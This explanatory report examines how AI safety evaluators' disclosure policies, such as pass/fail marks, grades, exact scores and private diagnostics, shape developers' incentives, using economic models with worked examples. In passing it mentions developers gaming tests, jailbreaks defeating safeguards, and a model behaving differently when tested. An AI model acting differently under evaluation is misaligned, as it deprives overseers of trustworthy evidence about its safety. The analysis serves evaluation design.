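# How much should an AI safety evaluator disclose? Pass/fail marks, grades, scores and diagnostics as incentives for developers

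## The evaluator's choice and how it reaches the developer

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI system for harmful or dangerous behaviour, usually by sending it many prompts and judging its responses. The evaluator runs the test and may be a government institute, a nonprofit or a specialist company. The developer is the company that builds the system and decides how much to spend on making it safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines safety as functioning in a way that avoids significant harm, whether from accidents or deliberate misuse. No test covers all of that, so this report uses "real safety" to mean how rarely and how mildly a system causes harm in use, whether or not a test captures it.

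Outside testing expanded during 2026. On 5 May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements let the government test models before release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these agreements but noted that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

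An evaluator also has to choose a disclosure policy, which is a rule, announced in advance, that sets what message to send for each test result and who receives it. The message might be a pass or a fail, one of a few grades, or the exact score. A developer that knows the policy will plan around it, so the choice of message can change how safe the system is before anyone tests it.

### Four parties, five moves

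*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of actor in AI evaluation: developers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. Four parties are enough to study incentives: the evaluator, the developer, the users or buyers who reward perceived safety, and the public who bear the harm. Funders resemble buyers here because they also direct money to developers with high scores.

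Users depend on the evaluator because they cannot assess a system's capabilities directly, and Dave and colleagues treat the scores as proxies for those capabilities. The analysis also needs to account for the public separately. A criminal might use a chatbot to empty the bank account of someone who was never its customer and whose purchases never rewarded or punished its developer.

The standard order of moves is this:

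1. The evaluator commits to a disclosure policy.
2. The developer sees the policy and invests in real safety, in gaming (effort that raises the test result without raising real safety), or in neither.
3. The evaluator runs the test.
4. The evaluator publishes the message that the policy prescribes for the result.
5. Users read the message and decide what to buy and how much to pay.

Some models also let the developer choose, between moves 1 and 3, whether to take the test. Most importantly, the evaluator picks its policy before the developer invests. An evaluator that picks its policy afterwards can still inform buyers, but it can no longer influence that round of spending.

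Real evaluation is repeated, and developers often have to guess the evaluator's policy. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, developers don't know how much weight a benchmark puts on coding, safety or other abilities. Each starts with a rough estimate and corrects it whenever its score differs from what it expected. An unannounced policy therefore still shapes investment, but later and less accurately.

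The test-taker in all of this is the developer, and a model that behaves differently under test weakens the link between score and safety.

### What to reveal, when, and to whom

The word "transparency" covers three decisions that an evaluator can make separately.

The evaluator decides what to reveal about the test beforehand. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot of a strict form of hidden test. Outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a cryptographically sealed environment, where Google could not see the test prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics, takes a middle course with its AILuminate benchmark by publishing 12,000 practice prompts and keeping another 12,000 private for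 the official test.

After testing a system, the evaluator decides what to publish. AILuminate results appear as five grades, from Poor to Excellent, which compare the system with a reference system. A system is graded Poor if it gives more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, and Very Good if it gives fewer than half as many. To be graded Excellent, it must give violating responses less than 0.1% of the time.

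The evaluator also decides what to tell only the developer. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI to identify weaknesses in their safeguards and make those safeguards stronger. Detailed findings of this kind, such as which prompts or hazards a system failed on, are diagnostics.

Evaluators combine these decisions in very different ways. techUK (2024) reported that the new UK institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publish selected results, and not label systems "safe" or "unsafe". Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counts only two detailed published evaluations, alongside results for 22 unnamed models. MLCommons names the systems it grades and publishes their grades for each hazard, so buyers and rivals can read a breakdown that another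 evaluator might send privately.

A buyer can use a named grade to choose one developer over another. Anonymous results may alarm buyers about AI systems in general, but they cannot help a buyer choose a careful developer over a careless one. Any influence the UK institute has on a particular company must therefore come mainly from what it tells that company in private.

### Hidden effort, hidden quality and promises

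Economists distinguish two reasons why buyers need an evaluator, moral hazard and adverse selection. Under moral hazard, others cannot see how much effort the developer made. Under adverse selection, the developer already knows its quality better than others do.

The AILuminate rules give an example of moral hazard. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) discourages techniques that raise test performance without a matching gain in safety. For example, a developer may not study the topics in the hazard categories and tune its system to selectively refuse questions about them. Violations can lead to a permanent ban. But MLCommons relies partly on periodic declarations from developers to check compliance, because outsiders cannot observe much of this conduct.

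With adverse selection alone, each system's quality is already fixed, and the evaluator can only sort the systems. With moral hazard, quality depends on what the developer does, which the evaluator can influence. Recent papers combine the two problems differently, which may explain why some of their results seem to conflict. Xiao (2026), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, studies agents who privately know their ability and then choose their quality exactly. Saeedi and Shourideh (2026), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, leave private ability out of their main model and assume that effort produces a noisy result. Neither paper is about AI. Their examples are students, sellers and certified firms, so each step in applying the results to AI developers needs checking.

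Commitment is the evaluator's ability to bind itself to a disclosure policy before seeing results. It matters because the evaluator's interests change once the developer has spent its money. If a system just misses the standard, the evaluator might prefer to pass it to avoid a quarrel or keep the developer's cooperation. A developer that expects this will aim for a lower standard from the start.

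A written, public rule helps. Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019) uses the example of school grades. The school may know its students' abilities before it sets its grading policy, as long as everyone knows how it assigns grades. The AILuminate cut-offs meet that condition, but the US government's voluntary framework for AI testing meets it less well. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Developers in the scheme may know its terms, but buyers who don't know them cannot tell how much a favourable result is worth.

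Full commitment is an idealisation. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models partial commitment, in which an institution follows its official rule with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message an interested party wants. Readers see the message but don't know whether the institution followed its rule. A buyer is in much the same position when reading a safety report from an evaluator that the developer pays, a conflict of interest that Dave and colleagues also note.

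### Paying with information

Kamenica describes three broad ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, for instance with payments or threats; making the desired action easier; and changing what they know. The evaluator in this theory cannot pay or fine the developer. It influences the developer by changing what users know, which affects what they pay for the developer's product.

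Write *q* for the safety of a system and *m* for the published message. Competing buyers pay what they expect the system to be worth to them given the message:

*w(m)* = E[*q* | *m*]

The developer chooses *q* to maximize its expected payment minus its cost. In Xiao's version the cost is *c(q)*/*θ*, where *θ* is the developer's ability, so a more able developer reaches any given level at lower cost. If the evaluator publishes exact results, the payment is *q*, and the developer keeps investing until one more unit of safety costs as much as buyers will pay for it.

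Suppose the evaluator lumps a range of results into one message. Buyers pay the same for every result in that range, so a developer gains nothing by improving within it. The payment jumps at the upper edge, so a developer just short of the edge gains a lot from a small improvement. In choosing a disclosure policy, the evaluator in effect chooses where the payment stays flat and where it jumps.

The evaluator can move rewards from one result to another but cannot add to the total, because buyers who understand the disclosure policy pay prices that, averaged over all the messages, equal the average safety of the systems. A regulator with a budget, by contrast, could offer a prize of any size.

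The device also depends on buyers who care and who read the message correctly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public, verified risk assessments give companies stronger incentives to adopt good practices, because departures from them would be visible. That is plausible, but the report does not measure those incentives. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate under ordinary use, but that safety fell in every model tested when testers used jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat the safeguards. The theory assumes that buyers know the grade covers ordinary use and discount it accordingly, which a hurried procurement officer may not do.

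Even perfectly informed buyers would pay less for safety than it is worth to society. Saeedi and Shourideh allow for this gap, using environmental ratings as their example. In AI, the gap is probably widest for misuse, where the customer may be the one doing the harm.

### Bayesian persuasion, and what effort changes

The theory starts from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which models how one party can influence another purely by choosing what evidence to produce. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants the right verdict. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always uncovers the truth yields convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. It then points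 to guilt in 60% of cases, and the judge convicts in all of them because half of those defendants are guilty. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still has no reason to decide otherwise. The prosecutor may choose any investigation but, under the commitment assumption described earlier, may not distort or conceal its result.

A safety evaluator's policy affects how safe the systems are, whereas the prosecutor's investigation does not affect how many people commit crimes. *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard* (Boleslavsky and Kim, 2018) shows how this difference changes the problem, using the same numbers in a different setting. A school wants its student hired, and an employer hires only if the student is at least 50% likely to be skilled. If the chance of skill is fixed at 30%, the school's best policy is to give the good grade to every skilled student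 and to three in seven of the unskilled.

Then they let skill depend on work that nobody else can see. A student who shirks is certainly unskilled. One who works becomes skilled with probability 30%, at a cost equal to one fifth of the value of the job. If an unskilled student gets the good grade with probability *x*, working is worthwhile only when

3/10 + (7/10)*x* − 1/5 ≥ *x*

which requires *x* to be no more than 1/3. The old policy, at 3/7, was too generous: a student could shirk and hope for a lucky grade. The school has to grade more strictly, the chance of a job falls from 60% to about 53%, and the employer gains, because a good grade now means a 56% chance of skill where it used to mean 50%.

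The same reasoning applies to a lenient safety mark. Each careless system that passes misleads buyers and also rewards its developer for carelessness. Disclosing nothing is sometimes the best policy for a persuader when quality is fixed, but in this model it leads developers to make no effort.

### Highest average, highest floor or best-informed users

The evaluator's best choice depends on its goal. It may want to maximize the average safety across developers, maximize the safety of the least safe developer (the floor), or give users as much information as possible about what they are buying.

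A small example based on Xiao's set-up shows the first two aims in conflict. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of developer, with abilities 4 and 1, and reaching safety *q* costs *q*²/2 divided by ability. With exact scores, each developer chooses a safety level equal to its ability. Now suppose the evaluator sets a standard, publishes exact scores for systems that meet it and gives all others the same fail mark. Buyers pay nothing for a failed system, so a developer will meet any standard up to twice its ability and invest nothing if the standard is higher.

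| Policy | Able developer | Weak developer | Average | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores for all | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Standard at 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Standard at 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The demanding standard gives the best average because it pushes the able developer to do far more than it otherwise would, but it also makes the weak developer stop trying. Xiao calls this the basic trade-off of a minimum standard. Which standard is best depends on how many developers of each kind there are.

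In that example, each developer reaches a predictable level, so users can work out the system's safety under all three policies, and the choice of policy doesn't affect how well informed they are. Informing users becomes a separate aim when results depend partly on luck. Suppose a system can turn out dangerous, adequate or excellent, with safety of 0, 6 or 10, and users adopt it if they expect safety of at least 5. Without effort, 40% of systems are dangerous and 60% adequate. With effort, 40% are still dangerous, but 20% are adequate and 40% excellent.

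If the evaluator publishes exact results, users adopt both adequate and excellent systems. The developer's system is adopted 60% of the time whether or not it makes an effort, so it makes none, and average safety is 3.6. If the evaluator instead reports only pass or fail, and passes only excellent systems, a failed system has an expected safety of 2 and users reject it. Effort now raises the chance of adoption from zero to 40%, and if the developer finds that increase worth the effort, average safety rises to 5.2. But because users can't tell adequate systems from worse ones, a third of the systems they reject are adequate ones they would have wanted. Boleslavsky and Kim find more generally that when the audience has only two possible actions, full information does not necessarily produce the most effort.

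Evaluators seldom commit to one aim. MLCommons wants its benchmark to guide development and inform purchasers, while the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* stresses public understanding. The type of harm offers some guidance on which aim to choose. Accidents happen roughly in proportion to use, which favours a high average, weighted towards the most widely used systems. Someone planning misuse can look for the weakest system available, so a high average gives little protection against them. The weakest system's safety matters less if systems that fail never reach the market, but a fail mark from an evaluator without regulatory power does not keep them off it.

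## Theory: pass/fail marks and exact scores when safety is measured exactly

With only two kinds of developer, an evaluator can find a good standard by trying a few standards. When developers' ability varies by degrees, the best policy depends on how many developers there are at each level. Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal quality certification*, showed that two simple policies are optimal under standard assumptions: a pass/fail mark, and lower censorship, which publishes exact results above a standard and groups together all results below it. Xiao extended this result to more distributions of ability and to policies that involve chance.

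Both assume that the test measures safety exactly. As before, a developer with ability *θ* pays *c(q)*/*θ* to reach safety *q*, and buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. A developer that doesn't invest earns nothing.

Exact scores are the natural benchmark because they give developers the highest combined profit. Buyers pay on average for the safety they get, so combined profit equals total safety minus total cost, and each developer maximizes its own share of that when it is paid for its exact result. An evaluator that shared the developers' aims would therefore publish exact scores. An evaluator that also counts harm to the public wants more safety, and a minimum standard can achieve this by leading developers to add safety beyond the point where an extra unit is worth its cost to buyers.

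### Where to put the bar

Suppose developers' abilities *θ* are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and safety *q* costs a developer *q*²/(2*θ*). With exact scores, a developer's profit is *q* − *q*²/(2*θ*), which is highest at *q* = *θ*, so average safety is 1.5.

Suppose the evaluator publishes only pass or fail, with the mark at *s*. No developer gains by exceeding the mark, so buyers pay *s* for a system that passes. Passing is worthwhile if this price at least covers the developer's cost, *s*²/(2*θ*), which requires ability *θ* of at least *s*/2.

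With a pass mark of 2, the weakest developer breaks even by passing, since it spends 2 and earns 2. Every other developer passes at a profit, and average safety rises to 2, a level that only the ablest developer would have chosen under exact scores. With a mark of 3, passing is worthwhile only for developers with an ability of at least 1.5. Half the developers reach 3, the other half invest nothing, and average safety falls back to 1.5. With a mark of 1, every developer passes but goes no further, so average safety is 1.

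Lower censorship gives different results when the standard is low, because able developers can still earn more by exceeding it.

| Standard | Share who meet it | Average, pass/fail | Average, lower censorship | Least safe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

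A pass/fail mark produces higher average safety than exact scores only if the mark lies between 1.5 and 3. Setting it slightly too low reduces average safety by the full amount of the error. Setting it slightly too high barely changes the average but makes some developers give up (a tenth of them at a mark of 2.2), which an evaluator watching only the average might not notice.

In this model, a pass/fail mark never does better than lower censorship at the same standard. Developers who would exceed the standard under exact scores still do so under lower censorship, and everyone else behaves as they would under pass/fail. Theorists who call pass/fail optimal here mean that it ties with lower censorship. An evaluator might still prefer pass/fail because it is simpler, results are noisy, or coarse grades attract more developers to a voluntary test, but the model includes none of these factors.

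A pass mark of 2 raises average safety by 0.5 but lowers developers' average profit from 0.75 under exact scores to about 0.61. Only the most able developer earns as much as under exact scores. The mark is therefore worth having if the public gains at least 0.27 from each unit of safety, on top of what buyers pay. Xiao finds that the best standard falls as an evaluator gives more weight to developers' costs (for the common distributions discussed below), until in the limit it no longer binds and exact scores are best.

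### How ability is spread

Zapechelnyuk solved the problem by treating certification as delegation, in which a principal lets an agent choose from a permitted set of actions. The evaluator in effect chooses which safety levels are worthwhile for a developer. A pass/fail mark corresponds to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and lower censorship lets the developer choose any safety level above a threshold.

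The two offers can be compared by starting from exact scores in the example and having the evaluator report all results from 1.4 up to just under 1.6 as the same. Developers with abilities between 1.4 and 1.5 then lower their safety to 1.4, because extra safety doesn't improve their reported result unless they reach 1.6. Those with abilities between 1.5 and 1.6 raise their safety to 1.6. Safety falls by 0.05 on average in the first group and rises by 0.05 in the second, so the change raises average safety only if the second group is larger.

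Xiao's conditions follow from this comparison. If developers become more numerous at every higher level of ability, each such gap gains more than it loses, and the evaluator should keep widening it until a single large jump remains. A pass/fail mark is then optimal, set so high that even the most able developer must do more than it would under exact scores. If developers become scarcer as ability rises, gaps in the middle lose more than they gain. But a gap at the bottom makes nobody drop out as long as the weakest developer can still reach the standard. The best policy is then lower censorship with the highest standard that the weakest developer will meet.

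When the distribution of ability has a single peak, as many do, lower censorship is again the best policy that doesn't involve chance. The most common level of ability is then among the developers who do exactly enough to meet the standard. Zapechelnyuk had already shown that pass/fail is also optimal for single-peaked distributions if abilities are close together. With the quadratic cost used here, close together means that the ablest developer is at most twice as able as the weakest, and the worked example is exactly at that limit.

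The pass mark that maximizes average safety can leave many developers investing nothing. If abilities run from almost 0 to 1 and the number of developers at each level is proportional to ability, Xiao's formula puts the best mark at about 1.15. Average safety is then about 0.77, compared with 0.67 under exact scores, but a third of the developers fail and invest nothing. An evaluator worried mainly about misuse should reject that trade-off. Where weak developers are the most common, the evaluator doesn't face this conflict, because everybody meets the standard that maximizes the average.

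If the distribution of ability has two peaks, the best policy can have two standards, so that developers receive a fail, a low pass or a high pass. Letting developers choose between an easy test and a hard one adds nothing, since Xiao shows that one well-designed rating can produce any outcome that a menu of tests could.

An evaluator of frontier AI systems deals with a handful of developers, so these smooth distributions are only a guide. The evaluator still has to judge whether developers near a proposed pass mark would make the extra effort to reach it or give up.

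### A seal for all, a report for some

Disclosing results at random can sometimes improve on all of these policies. In Xiao's scheme, the evaluator fails every system below a minimum standard and gives every other system a seal. It then publishes detailed reports on some of the sealed systems, chosen at random with a probability that depends on each system's result. When buyers see a seal without a report, they pay a price equal to the average safety of such systems.

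In one of Xiao's numerical examples, that average is 0.24. The publication probabilities below are invented to show how the incentives work.

| Safety | Chance of a published report | Expected price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 0.156 |
| 0.15 | 20% | 0.222 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 0.420 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.562 |

A weak developer that improves from 0.10 to 0.15 gains 0.066, more than the improvement is worth to buyers, because a report becomes less likely to reveal that it is below average. An able developer that improves from 0.60 to 0.70 gains 0.142, because a report becomes more likely to show how good its system is. These larger rewards at both ends come with a smaller reward in the middle, where improving from 0.15 to 0.60 earns only 0.198. The seal also makes just meeting the standard more valuable, since buyers often pay a developer at the standard as if it were average. The evaluator can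 therefore raise the standard without losing the weakest developers.

The scheme therefore helps when middling developers are scarce compared with both weak and able ones. Xiao's exact condition uses the elasticity of the density of ability, −*θf*′(*θ*)/*f*(*θ*), which is the percentage by which the density *f* falls when ability *θ* rises by 1%. If the density has a single peak and this elasticity never decreases beyond the peak, lower censorship is optimal even when the evaluator may use chance. Common distributions such as the lognormal meet this condition, and the Pareto distribution, whose elasticity is constant, is a borderline case. But if the elasticity decreases somewhere in the range where the best policy without chance would publish exact scores, every optimal policy involves chance.

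The gain in average safety can be tiny. In the example with the 0.24 seal, it is 0.37%, although the weakest developer's safety nearly doubles, from 0.02 to 0.038. Xiao also constructs a case where the gain is 10.69%, with about two thirds of developers clustered at the bottom and the rest spread thinly up to the top. Using chance becomes more attractive if the evaluator gives extra weight to weak developers. With weights inversely proportional to ability, the best policy involves chance even for a Pareto distribution.

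For an AI evaluator that cares about average safety, a publication lottery seems to add a lot of complexity for little benefit. It is easier to justify if the weakest system matters most, but buyers must then trust that the evaluator uses the stated odds, which they cannot check from a single draw. Xiao's evaluator has no motive to cheat, because it cares only about safety, which is already fixed when it publishes, but real evaluators that depend on developers' cooperation may have a motive.

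### The price of a grade boundary

So far, the purpose of a bar has been to get developers to make the effort to clear it. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which quality is fixed and effort only proves it. A better grade then has to take enough effort to earn that worse developers won't imitate better ones, and everyone who holds the grade has to make that effort.

Whitmeyer finds that a boundary between two grades costs the "mimicry pressure" at that point multiplied by the jump in reward across it. Rank developers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let *S(r)* be what one unit of proving effort costs the developer at rank *r*. This cost is lower for better developers. Mimicry pressure is

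*L(r)* = (1/*S(r)*) ∫ᵣ¹ *S(t)* d*t*

The integral appears because every developer above the boundary must make the effort that deters those below. No developer is above the top rank, so the pressure there is zero.

In one example, developers' qualities are spread evenly from 1 to 2, the unit cost of effort is 1 divided by quality, and the reward equals expected quality. Two grades that divide the developers at the median have average qualities of 1.25 and 1.75, so the reward jumps by 0.5 at the boundary. Multiplying this jump by the pressure at the median, 0.43, gives an average effort cost of about 0.22 per developer. Certifying every developer's exact quality raises that average to about 0.40.

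If the evaluator certifies exactly but gives the bottom tenth a single shared grade, this saves about 0.035 per developer, because distinctions within the bottom tenth had raised the effort required of everyone above. Buyers lose very little, since the systems they can no longer tell apart are nearly the same. If their benefit is the square of expected quality, they lose about 0.00008, roughly one four-hundredth of the saving. Whitmeyer proves that blurring a small enough interval at the bottom improves on exact certification under quite general conditions. The argument doesn't apply at the top, where there is almost no mimicry pressure to remove.

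Under stronger conditions, the best policy overall is lower censorship, which blurs only the scores at the bottom. It is enough that mimicry pressure falls with rank at a slowing rate, that buyers use the information to make decisions, and that developers do not get increasing returns from a better reputation. Whitmeyer also shows when an evaluator should use only a few grades. If splitting any group smaller than a fraction *δ* of the population does more harm than good, the best policy has at most 1 + 2/*δ* grades, which is five when *δ* is one half.

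These savings come from reducing wasted effort, and they don't make any system safer. Xiao and Whitmeyer both arrive at lower censorship, but for nearly opposite reasons. They would disagree about a boundary that makes developers work hard, because Xiao treats that work as extra safety and Whitmeyer treats it as wasted effort. A bar in AI probably produces some of both, but neither model can be used to determine the proportions.

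### When rank is the reward

Developers may also care about beating one another, for instance when a customer will choose only one supplier. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) studies students who care mainly about their rank in class and finds that coarse grades often motivate them better than exact marks. When students' abilities differ widely, the best absolute grading scheme is always coarse.

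Suppose a strong developer scores 90 if it works on safety and 80 if it doesn't, while a weak one never scores above 50. With exact scores, the strong developer comes first either way and has no reason to work on safety. If all scores below 85 get the same grade, it ties with the weak developer unless it does the work.

Dubey and Geanakoplos also find that the best scheme awards fewer top grades than there are top students, which keeps those students competing. Fixed cut-offs do better than grading on a curve if students' scores are independent. AI developers' scores may not be independent, since a new jailbreak can work on several companies' models at once.

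*Optimal grading contests* (Goel 2022) examines grades based only on rank, whose value comes from what they reveal about ability. The scheme that produces the most effort always identifies the best performer. How much it should reveal about the others depends on the distribution of abilities, because a more valuable middle grade encourages weak competitors but gives strong ones less reason to aim for the top. The best scheme may be a full ranking, a leaderboard that ranks only the top few, or at most three grades. A public leaderboard that ranks everyone therefore maximizes effort only in some markets.

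### Buyers who only say yes or no

A procurement office can often only accept or reject a system, not pay slightly more for a slightly safer one. Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, analyse this kind of selection when candidates start at different levels of quality and can spend resources to improve before the selector sees them. The selector could use a firm cut-off or let the chance of acceptance rise gradually with quality.

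Augias and Perez-Richet show that pass/fail selection is optimal if higher starting quality is no more common among candidates than lower (at least in the range that matters) and the investment needed to improve grows with the square of the improvement. A gradual rule would give candidates who already clear the cut-off a reason to improve, but under these conditions that gain is outweighed by two losses: the rule turns away some candidates who invested, and it discourages weaker ones who would have stretched to reach a firm line.

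The cut-off should be stricter than the minimum safety the selector would otherwise accept. Suppose an office benefits from any system with safety above 0, systems start out evenly spread between −2 and 2, and acceptance is valuable enough that a developer will improve by up to 1 to get it. With a cut-off at 0, developers who start just below it improve to 0, where their systems are worth nothing to the office, and the average benefit is 0.5. With a cut-off at 1, the average benefit is 0.625. The office has to be willing to refuse systems it would benefit from, and developers have to know this. When improvement becomes more expensive, the best cut-off moves down towards the office's own threshold, but more systems still fail to meet it.

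This seems to contradict Xiao, who recommends exact scores above a low standard when able developers are scarce, but the two results assume different rewards. Xiao's buyers pay more for each extra unit of safety, so exact scores give able developers a reason to keep improving. A buyer who can only accept or reject a system can't reward extra safety this way, however much detail the evaluator publishes. An evaluator therefore has more reason to use a pass mark if its results feed mainly into procurement than if they affect prices.

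### Failing and deploying anyway

In Xiao's model, a system that fails earns nothing, but an AI developer can fail a safety test and still sell a capable product. This difference alone does not remove the incentive to pass. If buyers pay 10 for a system's capabilities, plus an amount equal to the safety they expect, a pass at a mark of 2 still adds 2 to the price, and developers make the same decisions as in Xiao's model.

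How much buyers care about safety matters much more. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but concedes that it may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough, because many decisions follow price, convenience, speed or brand. Suppose buyers in the example with abilities from 1 to 2 pay only half as much for each unit of safety. With exact scores, every developer does half as much and the average falls from 1.5 to 0.75. With a pass mark at 2, only the most able developer can break even, so almost everyone gives up and the average falls from 2 to about zero. The best pass mark is now 1, which everyone meets. Exact scores are the safer choice for an evaluator that doesn't know how much its buyers care, and if it does use a pass mark, it should err on the low side.

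The effect of a demanding standard also depends on whether developers who fail may still deploy. With a pass mark of 3 in the original example, half the developers fail. If the law keeps them off the market, every system on sale has a safety of 3, but if they may deploy, half the systems on sale have a safety of zero. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* makes the same distinction between a licence, which professionals need in order to practise, and a certificate, which is optional.

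A binding rule also has drawbacks. Buehler and Schuett (2014), in *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed*, compare a compulsory minimum standard with certification in a market with two firms. A compulsory minimum makes the firms' products more alike, which intensifies competition and may deter a firm from entering. Certification leaves each firm free to sell a product that falls below the standard. When few consumers can judge quality for themselves, firms are willing to meet an ambitious certification standard, and certification improves welfare more than a compulsory minimum does. This argument favours certification for AI, because few buyers can judge its safety unaided. But the case for banning systems that fail the standard grows stronger as the harm to people other than the buyer and seller increases.

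### More than one kind of safety

All these models reduce safety to a single number. A system may resist requests for help with weapons and still give dangerous medical advice, and a developer graded on the total will improve whichever aspect of safety is easiest to improve.

Suppose a developer must reach a total of *s* across two hazards, and the second costs four times as much to reduce as the first. Reaching *q*₁ on the first and *q*₂ on the second costs (*q*₁² + 4*q*₂²)/(2*θ), so the cheapest way to pass is to get 80% of the total from the first hazard and 20% from the second. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring *s*/2 on each, but passing then costs about 56% more. Weak developers that could just reach the total can't meet both of these marks, so the evaluator may have to lower them to keep those developers trying.

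An evaluator may want to look at how a developer works as well as at its results. Camboni and Carnehl study tests that can measure both inputs, such as investment, and output. A test of inputs alone rewards effort directly but doesn't guarantee any level of output. Under their best pass/fail test, a developer passes if its output clears a high bar, or if its output clears a lower bar and its inputs also meet a threshold. For an AI system, the high bar might be a very low rate of harmful responses, while a developer with a merely acceptable rate might pass if it also documented adversarial testing before release. A weaker developer could then pass without matching the best results, as long as the evaluator can verify that the testing took place.

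## Theory: grades and scores when test results are noisy

In the examples so far, developers could choose their test results exactly. Real tests use a limited number of prompts, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a careful developer can get a poor result and a careless one can get a good result. A developer's effort therefore changes only the odds of each result.

Noise also changes what buyers learn from a fail mark. When the test measured safety exactly, a system failed because its developer hadn't invested, and buyers paid nothing for it. With noise, the developer may have invested and been unlucky. Suppose all developers are alike, buyers expect the same effort from each, and the result equals effort plus normally distributed noise. Exact scores then reward each extra unit of effort by 1, while a pass/fail mark rewards a little extra effort at a rate of at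 most 2/π, or about 0.64. A more precise test doesn't raise that limit, because it also shrinks the difference between systems that pass and systems that fail, so buyers pay almost the same for both. A well-placed pass mark therefore beat exact scores in the noiseless case only because buyers took a fail as proof that the developer hadn't invested.

### How effort moves the odds

In the model of Saeedi and Shourideh, a developer chooses effort *a* at a cost, and the test result *y* then occurs with probability density *g*(*y*|*a*). Let *p*(*y*) be the price the developer can expect after result *y*. Buyers can't see effort, so prices depend on the effort they expect, and working harder pays only by changing the odds. The reward for a little more effort is

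∫ *p*(*y*) *g*ₐ(*y*|*a*) d*y* = Cov(*p*(*y*), *ℓ*(*y*)), where *ℓ*(*y*) = *g*ₐ(*y*|*a*)/*g*(*y*|*a*)

Here *g*ₐ is the change in the density as effort rises, so *ℓ*(*y*) is the proportional change in the probability of result *y*. These changes average to zero because probabilities add to one, which is why the reward equals a covariance. The reward is positive if prices tend to be higher for results that effort makes more likely.

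The evaluator can change prices only by grouping results together, so that buyers pay the group's average value for each result in it. The reward for effort then falls by the probability of the group times the covariance, within the group, between a result's value and *ℓ*. Grouping therefore raises this reward only when the covariance is negative, meaning that the better results in the group tend to be weaker signs of effort than the worse ones.

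Saeedi and Shourideh distinguish three cases by the shape of *ℓ*:

- In the standard case, *ℓ* rises with the result throughout, so effort favours every better result over every worse one. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Any lumping weakens the reward, and full disclosure produces the most effort.
- In the expanding case, *ℓ* falls up to some result and rises after it. Effort makes both very bad and very good results more common, as research on a risky new method might. Lower censorship produces the most effort because it withholds the penalty for poor results that effort itself makes more likely.
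- In the compressing case, *ℓ* rises up to some result and then falls. Effort makes both extremes rarer, as maintenance does. Upper censorship produces the most effort because it keeps the penalties for poor results and removes the premium for top results that owe little to effort.

The table gives a small example of each case. Bad, ordinary and spotless results are worth 0, 5 and 10 to users. The last three columns show how much the developer's expected price rises with effort when buyers expect effort.

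| Odds of bad, ordinary, spotless | Exact scores | Ordinary and spotless lumped | Bad and ordinary lumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Expanding: 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Compressing: 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 to 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0 | 0.625 | −0.625 |

In the compressing case, the average result is 5 with or without effort, so exact scores don't reward effort. If the evaluator gives ordinary and spotless results the same pass, that pass is worth (0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 10)/0.8 = 6.25. Effort raises the chance of passing from 0.7 to 0.8, which increases the developer's expected payoff by 0.625. If the evaluator instead gives bad and ordinary results the same grade, that grade is worth 3.75 and a spotless result is worth 10. Effort makes the lower grade more likely, so it reduces the expected payoff by 0.625.

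Users gain nothing on average from this effort, but the public may. If each bad result also does 20 units of harm to outsiders, effort prevents 2 units of that harm on average. The evaluator can induce the effort without paying anyone if it costs the developer less than 0.625.

Lumping can raise effort substantially. In one of Saeedi and Shourideh's expanding examples, the result is normally distributed with a mean and a standard deviation both equal to effort, and effort *a* reduces the developer's payoff by *a*²/2. With exact scores, the developer chooses an effort of 1. Effort is highest, at about 1.22, when the evaluator lumps together the lowest 56% of results. If the standard deviation is four times effort, the best share to lump is 75%.

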